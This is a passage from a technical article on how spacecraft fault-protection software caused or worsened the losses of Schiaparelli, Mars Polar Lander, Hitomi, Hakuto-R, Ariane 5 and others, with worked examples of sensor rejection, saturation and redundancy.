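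Sloping ground would distort the result, and the software would have had to switch methods during descent. The lander's builder, Thales Alenia Space Italia, also studied the idea. Martella (2017), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Mission Lesson Learnt*, asked whether software in a similar situation could discard the attitude it had carried forward since separation and determine a new one with a completely different method.

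### The touchdown signal that Mars Polar Lander stored

Seventeen years earlier, another flag had probably destroyed a NASA lander. Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 during its descent, when it was sending no telemetry. Casani (2000), who had chaired JPL's review board, reported "compelling evidence" in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that the engines had shut down too early, but added that no flight data confirmed this and that other causes remained possible.

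Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was designed to react to the first leg that touched. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* traces what probably happened:

1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt produced false touchdown signals, which in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
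2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row set a flag, and nothing cleared it when the signal ended.
3. About 63 seconds later, at 40 metres, the software tested the sensors. It was to ignore any sensor that was already indicating touchdown, since that sensor had to be broken. By then the jolt was long over, and every sensor passed.
4. The flag was still on, the sensor counted as healthy, and the software now had permission to act on touchdown signals. It shut off the engines.

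The lander was descending at 13 metres per second at a height of 40 metres. Without thrust, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40)) instead of the planned 2.4.

The requirement for two readings in a row was a persistence filter, and it failed for the same reason that averaging failed on NEAR. A false signal longer than 10 milliseconds can cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a chamber that simulated Martian conditions. Both times, at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines. In a separate NASA review, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team considered an early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached powered descent.

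One line of code that reset the flag before each new reading would have prevented the failure on Mars Polar Lander. The programmers of the next lander had already added that line. Mars Polar Lander's system requirements forbade any use of the touchdown data above 40 metres, but the software specification left out that rule, so nobody tested for it. The software read the sensors early to keep the processor load constant.

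Engineers had seen the false signals in a leg test in June 1997, but colleagues who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later didn't know about them. A full test in 1998 might have revealed the problem, but a wiring fault kept the software from registering a touchdown even when technicians pushed up on the footpads. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that the team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test.

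On both landers, the software checked a working sensor but didn't correct a wrong value it had stored. Mars Polar Lander's sensors were working by the time of the check, but the software had already stored a false touchdown. Schiaparelli's radar was working, but the attitude the software had accumulated since entry was wrong. Testing the hardware can't find this kind of error, because the hardware may have recovered long before the test.

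### The lesson from Mars Observer

NASA had already studied how saturated gyroscopes and fault protection could combine. In August 1993, three days before its Mars Observer spacecraft was due to enter orbit, the spacecraft turned off its transmitter as planned, to protect the transmitter while small explosive charges opened valves in the fuel system. No signal ever came back. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), the most probable cause was a massive failure in the plumbing that pressurised the tanks, after fuel and oxidiser had mixed there. The board reached this conclusion by elimination, without direct evidence.

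Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* summarises how such a leak could have ended contact with the spacecraft. Gas and fuel escaping unevenly from under the thermal blanket would have made the spacecraft spin. The spin would have triggered contingency mode, the mission's name for safe mode, which would have cancelled the stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

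Simulations run after Mars Observer was lost showed that the leak could also have saturated the gyroscopes on several axes, according to NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994). Fault protection would then have prevented the spacecraft from dumping momentum, which it had to do to stop spinning. NASA concluded that fault protection must respond properly whatever state the spacecraft is in.

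This is weaker evidence than Schiaparelli's telemetry because it describes how software would have behaved after a leak that nobody observed. A leak that large might also have destroyed the spacecraft whatever the software did. But the design flaw doesn't depend on the leak. A spacecraft most needs to shed momentum when it is rotating too fast, and rotating too fast also saturates its gyroscopes.

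Two more of NASA's lessons from Mars Observer resemble later findings of the Schiaparelli inquiry. NASA's *Mars Observer Attitude Control Fault Protection* (1994) recommends designing fault protection to detect and respond to excessive attitude errors, and testing it on the flight spacecraft before launch, which nobody had done for Mars Observer. The craft also lost track of its attitude several times during its cruise. NASA's *Mars Observer Inertial Reference Loss* (1994) attributes this partly to the team using its own figures for gyroscope noise, which were more optimistic than the manufacturer's. Schiaparelli's team also relied on a favourable figure for a part made by another company.

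### What a saturated reading means

While a gyroscope is over its limit, its reading is a lower bound, meaning the craft is turning at least that fast in that direction. After the rate drops back below the limit, the flag stays on, but it then means only that the rate exceeded the limit at some point in the past second, so the reading is no longer a lower bound. Schiaparelli's software treated the reading as an exact measurement throughout.

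The difference is large. Suppose engineers know a lander can't rotate faster than 300 degrees per second (an invented figure). During real saturation, the rate lies between 187.5 and 300, so after 15 milliseconds the attitude is uncertain by 112.5 × 0.015, or 1.7 degrees. If only the flag is left, the rate could be anything from 300 in one direction to 300 in the other. After one second, the possible attitudes span 600 degrees, more than a full turn, so the attitude is unknown.

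Software can represent this by storing an uncertainty with every estimate and enlarging it during saturation. A common way to combine two estimates is to weight each by 1 ÷ uncertainty². Suppose the gyroscopes put the lander 165 degrees from upright, while the radar beams put it at 0 degrees with an uncertainty of 5 degrees:

- if the gyroscope estimate has an uncertainty of 1 degree, the weights are 1 and 0.04, and the combined angle is 159 degrees
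- if saturation has raised that uncertainty to 100 degrees, the weights are 0.0001 and 0.04, and the combined angle is 0.4 degrees

The measurements are the same in both cases. (Real navigation software handles angles more carefully than this average does, but it weights estimates on the same principle.)

For the follow-up mission, the board recommended correct saturation limits and a design that could handle saturation, for example by ignoring the inertial unit while the parachutes opened. Ignoring the unit would have prevented Schiaparelli's false rotation, but it means assuming that the lander doesn't turn during the gap. That assumption is much better for a lander that swings back and forth than for one that tumbles, and in either case the uncertainty in the estimated orientation still has to grow. The board also recommended making full use of the two inertial units planned for that mission.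 Identical units with the same limit would saturate together, so the second one helps only if it has a wider range or if the software can keep it from sharing the error.

Schiaparelli's accelerometers offered another way to estimate its rotation while the gyroscopes were saturated. They sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so they also registered its rotation as acceleration. After the crash, investigators calculated the rotation from the accelerometer data and found that it agreed well with the gyroscope readings.

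All these remedies make it easier for software to set a sensor's data aside, which is dangerous when the data is good. Checks on the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi and the lunar lander Hakuto-R both removed good data. A saturation flag at least identifies which sensor is doubtful and roughly when, but if two sensors simply disagree, the software has to work out from other evidence which one is wrong.

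## What happens when software rejects the sensor that is right?

On 26 March 2016, the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi turned slowly away from the Sun while its software rejected accurate readings from its star tracker. Six hours later, Hitomi went into safe mode, spun faster and faster, and broke up. In April 2023, the software on a lander descending to the Moon discarded correct altimeter readings, and the lander ran out of fuel about five kilometres above the surface. Both spacecraft relied on a bad estimate alone, whereas Schiaparelli's software had combined a bad estimate with a good measurement.

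The 2.7-tonne Hitomi spacecraft was lost after 38 days in orbit. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reconstructs the loss from a few short radio contacts, simulations and observations of the debris.

### A rotation that existed only in software

Even when a spacecraft is still, its gyroscopes report a slight rotation, which engineers call the bias. The software estimates the bias and subtracts it:

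rotation rate = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

Hitomi's software estimated the bias by comparing the attitudes from the gyroscopes and the star tracker. It used a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual measurement. The filter's gain sets how far the estimate moves. After each turn to a new target, the software restarted the filter with a high gain so that astronomers would lose little observing time. The bias estimate then rose sharply for a short time, until further star tracker readings brought it down. This had happened after earlier turns without harm.

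On 26 March, the readings stopped at the wrong moment. JAXA gives these times, several of them estimates:

| Time (Japan) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:22 | Planned end of the turn to a new target |
| 04:09 | Star tracker starts searching for stars, after Earth has left its view |
| 04:10 | Star tracker finds stars; filter restarts; star tracker loses them again |
| 04:14 | Star tracker is working again; software rejects its readings |
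| 05:49 | First radio contact since the turn |
| 10:04 | Last radio contact ends |
| 10:06 to 10:10 | Safe hold begins |
| 10:37 | Satellite breaks up |

The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was still and its gyroscopes read almost zero, so the software calculated a rotation of 0 − 21.7 = −21.7 degrees per hour. It used the reaction wheels to counter this apparent rotation, which set the satellite turning at 21.7 degrees per hour in the opposite direction. The gyroscopes then read 21.7, so the calculated rotation was zero and the software made no further correction.

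### Less than three minutes to cross the limit

The star tracker could have corrected this as soon as it was working again. But the software ignored any star tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the time to build up that difference is

1 ÷ 21.7 × 60 ≈ 2.8 minutes

The star tracker resumed about four minutes after the filter restarted. By then the difference was 21.7 × 4 ÷ 60, or about 1.4 degrees. JAXA gives the times only to the minute, so the interval may have been three to five minutes and the difference 1.1 to 1.8 degrees. Even the low end is over the limit. If the star tracker had recovered a little more than a minute earlier, the software would probably have accepted its readings and corrected the bias.

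After that, the software could not recover by itself, because the difference kept growing and only the rejected readings could have reduced it. The star tracker could deliver four readings a second, so the software must have rejected tens of thousands of them.

According to JAXA, the designers chose this rule because the star tracker sometimes produced bursts of noise, which they wanted to keep out of the estimate, and because the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without the star tracker. They expected ground controllers to deal with any longer-lasting disagreement.

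Both reasons hold in normal operation. The star tracker's usual error was 8.8 arcseconds, so a difference of 1 degree (3,600 arcseconds) was about 400 times that and looked like a glitch. The true gyroscope bias was about 0.3 degrees per hour, which would take more than three hours to cause a 1-degree error. But for a few minutes after every filter restart, the estimated bias could be wrong by 70 times that much. The high gain suited an estimate that engineers expected to need large corrections, yet under the 1-degree rule the software trusted that same estimate over the star tracker.

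The star tracker was a new design and had already behaved irregularly 19 times since launch. JAXA thinks it had too few bright stars to work with on 26 March because a setting that the team planned to adjust later was still at its default value. Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but the team was using only one until the adjustments were complete. If both had been in use, the software would have ignored both whenever either was unavailable, because switching between using one tracker and using two could make the pointing drift for minutes.

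### Why the Sun sensor played no part

Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, which could have shown that the satellite was turning away from the Sun. In normal observation the Sun could be up to 30 degrees from the direction the solar panels faced, but the sensor was accurate only up to 20 degrees. The designers feared that it would trigger safe hold needlessly and interrupt observations, so they had fault protection use a Sun angle calculated from the estimated attitude. If the estimate was wrong, the calculated Sun angle was wrong too, and the check passed.

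According to JAXA, they also considered two other triggers, one for when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off and one for when the software had gone too long without using a star tracker reading. They left both jobs to controllers, who were to watch a counter of missed updates in the telemetry, but nobody gave them clear enough instructions.

The 41-degree trigger would have left plenty of time. During the last contact, the Sun was about 123 degrees off. Turning back from 123 to 41 degrees at 21.7 degrees per hour takes 3.8 hours, so Hitomi passed 41 degrees shortly after six in the morning, about four hours before safe hold began.

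Controllers also had time to notice the problem. Hitomi was in a low Earth orbit, and stations in Spain and Australia were in contact with it three times between 05:49 and 10:04, for 38 minutes in total. The telemetry showed low power, odd temperatures and the stuck bias. But since 17 March, the team had used these stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry. The designers had replaced an automatic check with a human one, which the operators had stopped doing during those contacts.

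Some of the engineers knew about part of the problem from a design review, where a committee confirmed that the bias estimate rose when the filter restarted. The committee later decided that no adjustment was necessary, though not all members agreed. JAXA found that the project had detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety.

### From full wheels to a spin

Hitomi normally used magnetic torquers, electromagnets that push against Earth's magnetic field, to keep momentum from building up in its reaction wheels. The software has to know the satellite's attitude to make the torquers push in a useful direction. Because its attitude estimate was wrong, the torquers removed little momentum, and the wheels accumulated it. During the last contact, the wheels' momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the permitted 120.

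A few minutes later the wheels reached the limit. Fault protection correctly determined that they could no longer control the satellite and switched to a safe hold that uses thrusters. The procedure was to switch to backup units, slow any rotation above 0.08 degrees per second, find the Sun, and then rotate slowly with the solar panels facing it.

When safe hold began, Hitomi was rotating at 0.006 degrees per second. JAXA calculates that the boom carrying one of the spacecraft's instruments would break off at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels at about 150. The response therefore increased the rotation rate by a factor of at least 15,000 in about half an hour.

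No telemetry survives from that half hour because the last contact had just ended. JAXA simulated the safe hold with the thruster settings that were on board, and the simulated satellite spun faster until its panels would have failed. The paths of 11 pieces of debris, traced backwards, also meet at 10:37. Five days later, a telescope recorded the satellite's brightness changing every 5.2 seconds, which would mean it was spinning at 69 degrees per second if each cycle was one rotation. These findings are good evidence for the spin, although they can't show each thruster firing.

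JAXA believes that a Sun sensor with a wide enough view would have prevented the whole sequence. At 30 degrees, it would have triggered a different safe hold, one that used the reaction wheels. The switch to a backup computer would have reset the bias, the torquers would have worked again, and the satellite would not have needed its thrusters.

### Six minus signs

The error in the thruster settings was unrelated to the star tracker. On 25 February, JAXA and its support company decided to recalculate the settings from the thrusters' actual performance, a task that the prelaunch plans did not include. On 28 February, Hitomi extended its boom, which changed its mass distribution and therefore how long each thruster had to fire to produce a given turn.

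One software tool calculated a table of 24 numbers, and an operator typed them into a second tool. Six were negative and had to be entered as positive. The operator had used both tools before but was doing this job for the first time and didn't know about the conversion. Developers had built the tools for their own tests, so there was no manual and no training.

The settings were firing times, which can't be negative. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers, for a request to turn in the negative direction about one axis. To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them:

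| Thruster | Correct time | Time with the wrong sign | Time after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Thrusters 2 and 4 should have fired, but 1 and 3 fired instead, and that pair turns the satellite in the positive direction. Requests for a positive turn still worked, so on every axis the satellite could speed up in the positive direction but not brake. Each attempt to slow it down made it spin faster, which led to a stronger attempt.

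A simulator run would probably have revealed the error. The support company was busy that day, and one operator verbally asked another to run the simulator but didn't explain that the thruster settings needed checking. Nobody verified the results. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing the omission, and the settings stayed on board for 27 days. As with NEAR's abort script, the team had not tested the version of the response that flew.

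Fault protection therefore harmed Hitomi twice. The satellite would probably never have entered safe hold that day without the 1-degree rule, and safe hold would probably have saved it if the signs had been correct.

### A crater rim that looked like a broken altimeter

The Japanese company ispace first tried to land on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, with Hakuto-R Mission 1. The lander estimated its altitude with an inertial measurement unit and compared the estimate with the reading from a laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to the ground. According to SpaceNews, the two matched until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater.

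There the ground dropped by about three kilometres, and the measured altitude rose by the same amount. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude then differed from the estimate by more than the software allowed. The software classified the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its real altitude was about five kilometres.

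The lander kept descending at 1 metre per second until its fuel ran out. At that speed, the remaining five kilometres would have taken 83 minutes. A free fall from that height under lunar gravity (1.62 metres per second squared) would have taken about 79 seconds and ended at 127 metres per second, which fits the company's figure of more than 100.

The rim explains only three of the five kilometres, and ispace's analysis doesn't account for the rest. The inertial estimate may have drifted by that much once the software stopped correcting it.

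Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Draper, an American engineering company, had written the software, but ispace accepted the blame because Draper had followed ispace's requirements.

The filter might have worked at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that ispace chose the new site only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace's analysis gives no date for the change. The right limit on how far a reading may differ from an estimate depends on the terrain, so ispace should have reviewed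 the limit when it changed the site.

### What ispace changed

After the crash, ispace said it would revise the software and simulate landings over a wider range of conditions. Its second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025, again without a correct altitude estimate, but for a different reason. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder itself had delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, and ruled out the guidance software as a cause. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* lists a poorly reflecting surface, wear during the flight and the speed of the descent as possible reasons for the late readings.

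*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials said the software fixes had worked. This is weak evidence about the filter, because the flight probably never tested how the new software handles a three-kilometre drop in the ground. Resilience was heading for the middle of Mare Frigoris, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, and a lunar mare is a lava plain.

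An outside review made seven recommendations, which appear in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). They go beyond the rangefinder and include better design and validation of fault protection, more resources for testing, and terrain-relative navigation, which finds a lander's position by comparing images of the ground with a map. ispace says it will install such a system, but none of these changes has flown yet. The company's next lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due for launch in 2028, according to the Japanese news site sorae in *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

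### Two accidents with opposite lessons

After Schiaparelli crashed, Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended that landers reject impossible jumps in measured altitude. Hakuto-R had a similar check, and it caused the crash. An engineer who read only one of the two reports could easily repeat the accident described in the other.

| Spacecraft | Correct measurement | Wrong estimate | What the software used |
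|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | Distance to the ground | Attitude | Both, combined |
| Hitomi | Attitude from the stars | Attitude and gyroscope bias | The estimate |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1 | Distance to the ground | Altitude | The estimate |

The two checks apply to different quantities. Schiaparelli's impossible value was an altitude that the computer had calculated from the radar range and its own attitude estimate. If a calculated altitude is impossible, something in the calculation is wrong, but the check can't identify which part. Hakuto-R's filter tested a sensor reading against an estimate, and when the two disagreed, it always treated the sensor as wrong.

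The lander's height above a fixed level and its distance to the ground also differ in how fast they can change. A lander falling at 100 metres per second can't lose more than about 100 metres of height in a second. Its distance to the ground has no such limit, because it may cross a cliff. A rule that rejects sudden changes is therefore safe for height above a fixed level, but not for a rangefinder reading over rough terrain. A negative distance to the ground is always impossible.

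The Schiaparelli board also suggested comparing altitude with the timeline predicted before the flight. On Hakuto-R, that check would have made things worse. The software had steered the lander to follow the plan according to its estimated altitude, so the estimate reached zero on schedule, while the true reading didn't match the timeline. The timeline contained the same mistaken assumption about the ground as the estimate, so it wasn't independent evidence.

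The sensor was right in all three accidents, but when a filter correctly removes a bad reading, the mission continues and nobody writes an inquiry report. The accidents therefore show that estimates can be wrong but not how often, so they don't establish that software should usually trust the sensor.

### Telling a bad reading from a bad estimate

A rejected reading is more likely to be right if it keeps repeating, just as an alarm is more credible after three bad readings in a row. If 1 reading in 1,000 is a random glitch (an invented figure) and glitches are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. At four readings a second, Hitomi could have ruled out random noise in under a second.

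Repeated disagreement doesn't show whether the estimate is bad or the sensor is broken, but the pattern of the readings can help. If the ground has dropped by three kilometres, later readings should fall as the lander descends, staying about three kilometres above the estimate. A broken rangefinder is more likely to give erratic or constant readings. On Hitomi, the difference grew steadily at a rate almost exactly equal to the estimated bias, as it would if the bias were wrong.

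JAXA's first technical lesson is to limit how long software can reject the star tracker and rely on its own estimate. But how well a time limit works depends on what the software does when it expires. Schiaparelli's software had a time limit, and when it expired, the software accepted the radar without correcting the attitude. Hitomi's star tracker measured the complete attitude, so Hitomi's software could have replaced its estimate with that measurement and restarted the filter.

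How long software can safely reject a sensor depends on what other sensors it can use. Hitomi could point using its gyroscopes for hours if its estimate of their bias was correct. A lander without a working altimeter has much less to rely on, as was the case for Resilience when its altimeter readings came too late. Permanently rejecting a lander's only altimeter therefore offers little protection, even if the altimeter is broken. Ignoring isolated bad readings is more useful, as long as the software keeps checking whether the sensor has become consistent again.

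Software can also check its own estimate for contradictions. Once Hakuto-R's estimated altitude reached zero, the lander should have touched the ground within seconds. When it didn't, that was evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the software could have started using the rangefinder again. Early detection would have mattered because a slow descent uses a lot of fuel. Descending five kilometres at 1 metre per second takes engine thrust equivalent to a speed change of about 8,100 metres per second (1.62 × 5,000). Falling freely and braking at the last moment would take at least 127 metres per second. If the software had detected the error early, the lander might have had enough fuel for a faster descent, but ispace's analysis doesn't establish whether it would have.

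A third source of information is stronger evidence, provided that it doesn't depend on the disputed estimate. JAXA recommends using the Sun sensor and the power from the solar panels. As a flat panel turns away from the Sun, its power falls roughly with the cosine of the angle. By the 05:49 contact, Hitomi had turned about 36 degrees, enough to cut the power by about a fifth if the panels had started out facing the Sun directly, and the telemetry showed a drop. Either source would have supported the star tracker. On Hakuto-R, terrain-relative navigation could have supported the rangefinder, and even a stored map of the route would have shown the three-kilometre drop in the terrain.

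The most general remedy is to let the limit grow with the uncertainty of the estimate. A common rule accepts a reading if

difference ≤ 3 × √(uncertainty of estimate² + uncertainty of sensor²)

Suppose Hitomi's software had treated the bias as uncertain by 20 degrees per hour after the restart (an invented figure). After four minutes, the attitude would have been uncertain by about 1.3 degrees (20 × 4 ÷ 60). The star tracker's own error is negligible, so the limit would have been 4 degrees, and the software would have accepted the 1.4-degree difference. The actual limit was fixed, so it did not widen to allow larger corrections as the software's estimate got worse.

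The rule works only if the stated uncertainty is realistic. A filter can settle on a wrong value after a few readings and report almost no uncertainty. Over the Moon, the rule also has to include uncertainty about the height of the terrain. If a lander's altitude estimate has an uncertainty of 100 metres and the terrain varies by 200 metres, the limit is about 670 metres, and the software rejects a change of 3,000 metres. If the terrain varies by 1,500 metres, the limit rises to about 4,500 metres and the software accepts the change, but it would also accept a reading from a broken rangefinder that was wrong by 4,000 metres. A good map reduces this problem because the software can subtract the expected drop in the terrain and keep the limit narrow.

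## What happens when protection switches off equipment the vehicle still needs?

In most fault responses, the software stops using a suspect sensor, engine or computer, and the vehicle carries on with what is left, as Hakuto-R did without its only altimeter. Spare units make this less dangerous, but a single cause can affect several of them at once. The software can then have a good reason to stop using each one and still leave the vehicle with too little equipment to fly.

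### Ariane 5: the backup had already stopped

The European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two inertial units that shut themselves down although their hardware had not failed.

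The units were identical in hardware and software. One guided the rocket while the other ran on standby. In both, the software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The software came from the older Ariane 4, which gains horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the new rocket's behaviour as normal for the first 36 seconds of the sequence, which is about half a minute after lift-off. Then the number outgrew its format:

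1. The standby unit detected the error and stopped its processor.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same.
3. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, because that was already off.
4. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read it as flight data, which seemed to show a large error in the rocket's attitude.
5. To correct this imaginary error, the main computer swivelled the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the boosters began to tear off, and that triggered the self-destruct system.

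The failed calculation was part of a routine that aligns the inertial unit before lift-off, and it had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers had kept the routine running for a while after lift-off so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 inherited this feature but didn't need it. The software could have discarded the result and continued without any harm to the rocket.

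Instead, the specification told each unit to report any such error, record it and stop the processor. Lions blames the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. Stopping one unit and switching to the other makes sense for those failures, but on Ariane 5 the other unit had the same error.

The programmers had found seven conversions that could overflow this way and protected four of them. They left three unprotected to keep the processor's load below 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a wide margin. That may have been true of Ariane 4, but the unit's requirements didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers used simulated signals in place of the real units, much as Schiaparelli's contractor used a mathematical model. After the accident, investigators ran the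 software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### What a shared cause does to a spare

Suppose a unit has a 1% chance of failing during a flight (an invented figure). If failures are independent, two units both fail in 1 flight in 10,000, and three in 1 flight in a million. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that strikes every unit at once. The chance of losing them all is roughly

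shared failures + (individual failures)ⁿ

where n is the number of units. For two units that is 0.0005 + 0.0095², or 0.00059.

| Failures with a shared cause | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 flight in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With even a small shared part, the third unit adds almost nothing. Ariane 5's overflow belongs in the last row because identical units on that trajectory, however many there were, would all have stopped within the same fraction of a second.

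The timing could have revealed the shared cause. If each unit breaks down at random once in 10,000 hours (again an invented figure), the chance that the second does so within 72 milliseconds of the first, one cycle of Ariane's data, is about 2 in a billion. Two identical errors that close together almost certainly have one cause. But each unit followed its own instruction to stop, regardless of what the other was doing.

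The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending "best effort data", and that software should, where technically feasible, confine an error to the task where it occurs. Under the second recommendation, the overflow would have stopped only the unneeded alignment task, and the guidance would have kept running.

### Challenger: two bad sensors and a good engine

On 29 July 1985, one of the space shuttle Challenger's three main engines shut down 5 minutes and 43 seconds after lift-off on mission STS-51F. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) reports that a review of the data soon identified failed sensors, rather than an engine failure, as the probable cause.

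Each engine had two temperature sensors on the turbine of its high-pressure fuel pump. If the turbine overheated, the engine could explode within moments, so a computer was to shut it down first. Howell (1987), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle*, describes how the computer treated a failing sensor:

- If the reading was above 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 1,340 °C), it was impossible, and the computer ignored that sensor from then on.
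- If the reading was above the shutdown limit but still possible, and stayed there for 40 milliseconds, it counted as a vote to shut the engine down.
- One vote could not stop the engine while the other sensor was in use and reading normally. Once the computer had rejected the other sensor, one vote was enough.

A sensor that broke outright was fairly harmless because its reading jumped to an impossible value, which the computer rejected. A sensor that failed gradually was more dangerous because its reading could pass through the range where a high value looked real. Howell's data included 26 failures of the older sensor model, and in 22 of them the computer rejected the sensor immediately. In the other four, the sensor's reading first counted as a vote to shut down a healthy engine.

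The centre engine suffered one failure of each sort. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) says that one sensor started to fail two minutes after lift-off and its readings drifted. The other sensor failed at 3 minutes 41 seconds. Rejecting it was correct, but left the protection relying on the drifting sensor alone, and two minutes later that sensor's reading passed the limit. All other measurements on the engine looked satisfactory.

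Challenger was already high and fast enough to reach a lower orbit on its two remaining engines. The crew burned nearly two tonnes of manoeuvring propellant to lighten the shuttle and continued to orbit.

### Limits on, limits off

The sensors on the remaining engines could fail in the same way, so whether to leave automatic shutdown on depended on whether the shuttle could bear to lose another engine. The answer changed several times in four minutes. Oliver's *Abort-to-Orbit* (1991), which reprints an article from the newsletter of NASA's Johnson Space Center, describes how the flight controllers handled it:

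| Time after lift-off | Situation | Automatic shutdown of the other two engines |
|---|---|---|
| 5:43 | Centre engine stops | The system turns it off |
| About 7:00 | One engine would be enough to reach a runway in Europe | Controllers have it turned on again |
| 8:00 to 8:10 | Losing an engine would leave no safe way to drop the fuel tank | Still on |
| 8:13 | A sensor on a second engine passes the limit | Controllers have it turned off |
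| 9:42 | Engines stop as planned | |

Jenny Howard, the controller who watched the engines, made the last decision. Three of the six sensors had now failed. Oliver writes that the remaining sensor on the second engine was also approaching its limit, but according to the mission report it stayed within its limits throughout. Howard's decision therefore removed a real danger, but nobody knows whether the engine would have stopped without it.

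A second shutdown would not necessarily have killed the crew either. Brian Perry, who was following the trajectory, said there was always an acceptable place to land, and that the problem was where the external tank would come down. Challenger reached an orbit of about 200 by 265 kilometres, raised it with further burns and stayed up a day longer than planned.

The temperature limits were still a reasonable precaution. Two years later, Howell estimated the risks for a launch with three engines. Without the limits, the chance that a turbine would overheat was 3.3%. With the limits and the older sensors, the chance of missing an overheating turbine was 0.0016%, and the chance of stopping a healthy engine was 0.11%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the limits cut the risk by a factor of 29. About 97% of shutdowns would be correct, compared with 9% for the invented burn monitor, because real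 overheating was much more common than a false shutdown.

Howell's model assumes that sensors fail independently. At the older model's failure rate, a flight with six sensors should average about 0.3 failures, and three or more should fail in only about 1 flight in 450. Three failed on Challenger. This is weak evidence against independence, because it is a single flight chosen for its unusual number of failures. But a shared cause is plausible, since the sensors were thin platinum wires operating near the highest temperatures they could withstand.

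The assumption matters for Howard's decision. For the last 89 seconds of the burn, Howell's rates give about a 0.13% chance that the last good sensor on the second engine would falsely stop it, and about a 0.2% chance that one of the two running engines would really overheat. On those figures, automatic shutdown should have stayed on. But sensors were failing that day at ten times the average rate. If the same factor applies to false votes, the chance of a false shutdown rises to 1.3%, about six times the chance of a real overheat.

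Even that doesn't settle the matter, because an exploding engine would have been much worse than a badly placed fuel tank. The controllers were relying on Howard to watch the engines and react quickly enough if one really overheated, which the newsletter called a gamble.

### Starliner: the thrusters really were weak

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule was approaching the International Space Station on its first flight with astronauts when its software took five thrusters out of use, one after another. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reprints the main technical findings of an independent team NASA appointed to investigate. All five had triggered "fail-off" detection, which looks for a thruster that doesn't deliver thrust when the software commands it to fire.

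Starliner temporarily could not control all six degrees of freedom, meaning movement along three axes and rotation about them. It could no longer move forward and had weaker control of pitch and yaw. According to a passage quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could not dock until controllers recovered some of the thrusters.

The thrusters were producing too little thrust, so this was not simply a false alarm. The investigators give two probable physical causes. Some of the oxidiser had vaporised in the hot thrusters, so less reached the combustion chamber, and Teflon seals in the oxidiser valves had bulged into the flow. The flight software's heavy use of the thrusters contributed, but the astronauts' manual flying did not cause the detections. Aerospace America reported on the day of the release that the root cause was still unknown, so these explanations may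 change.

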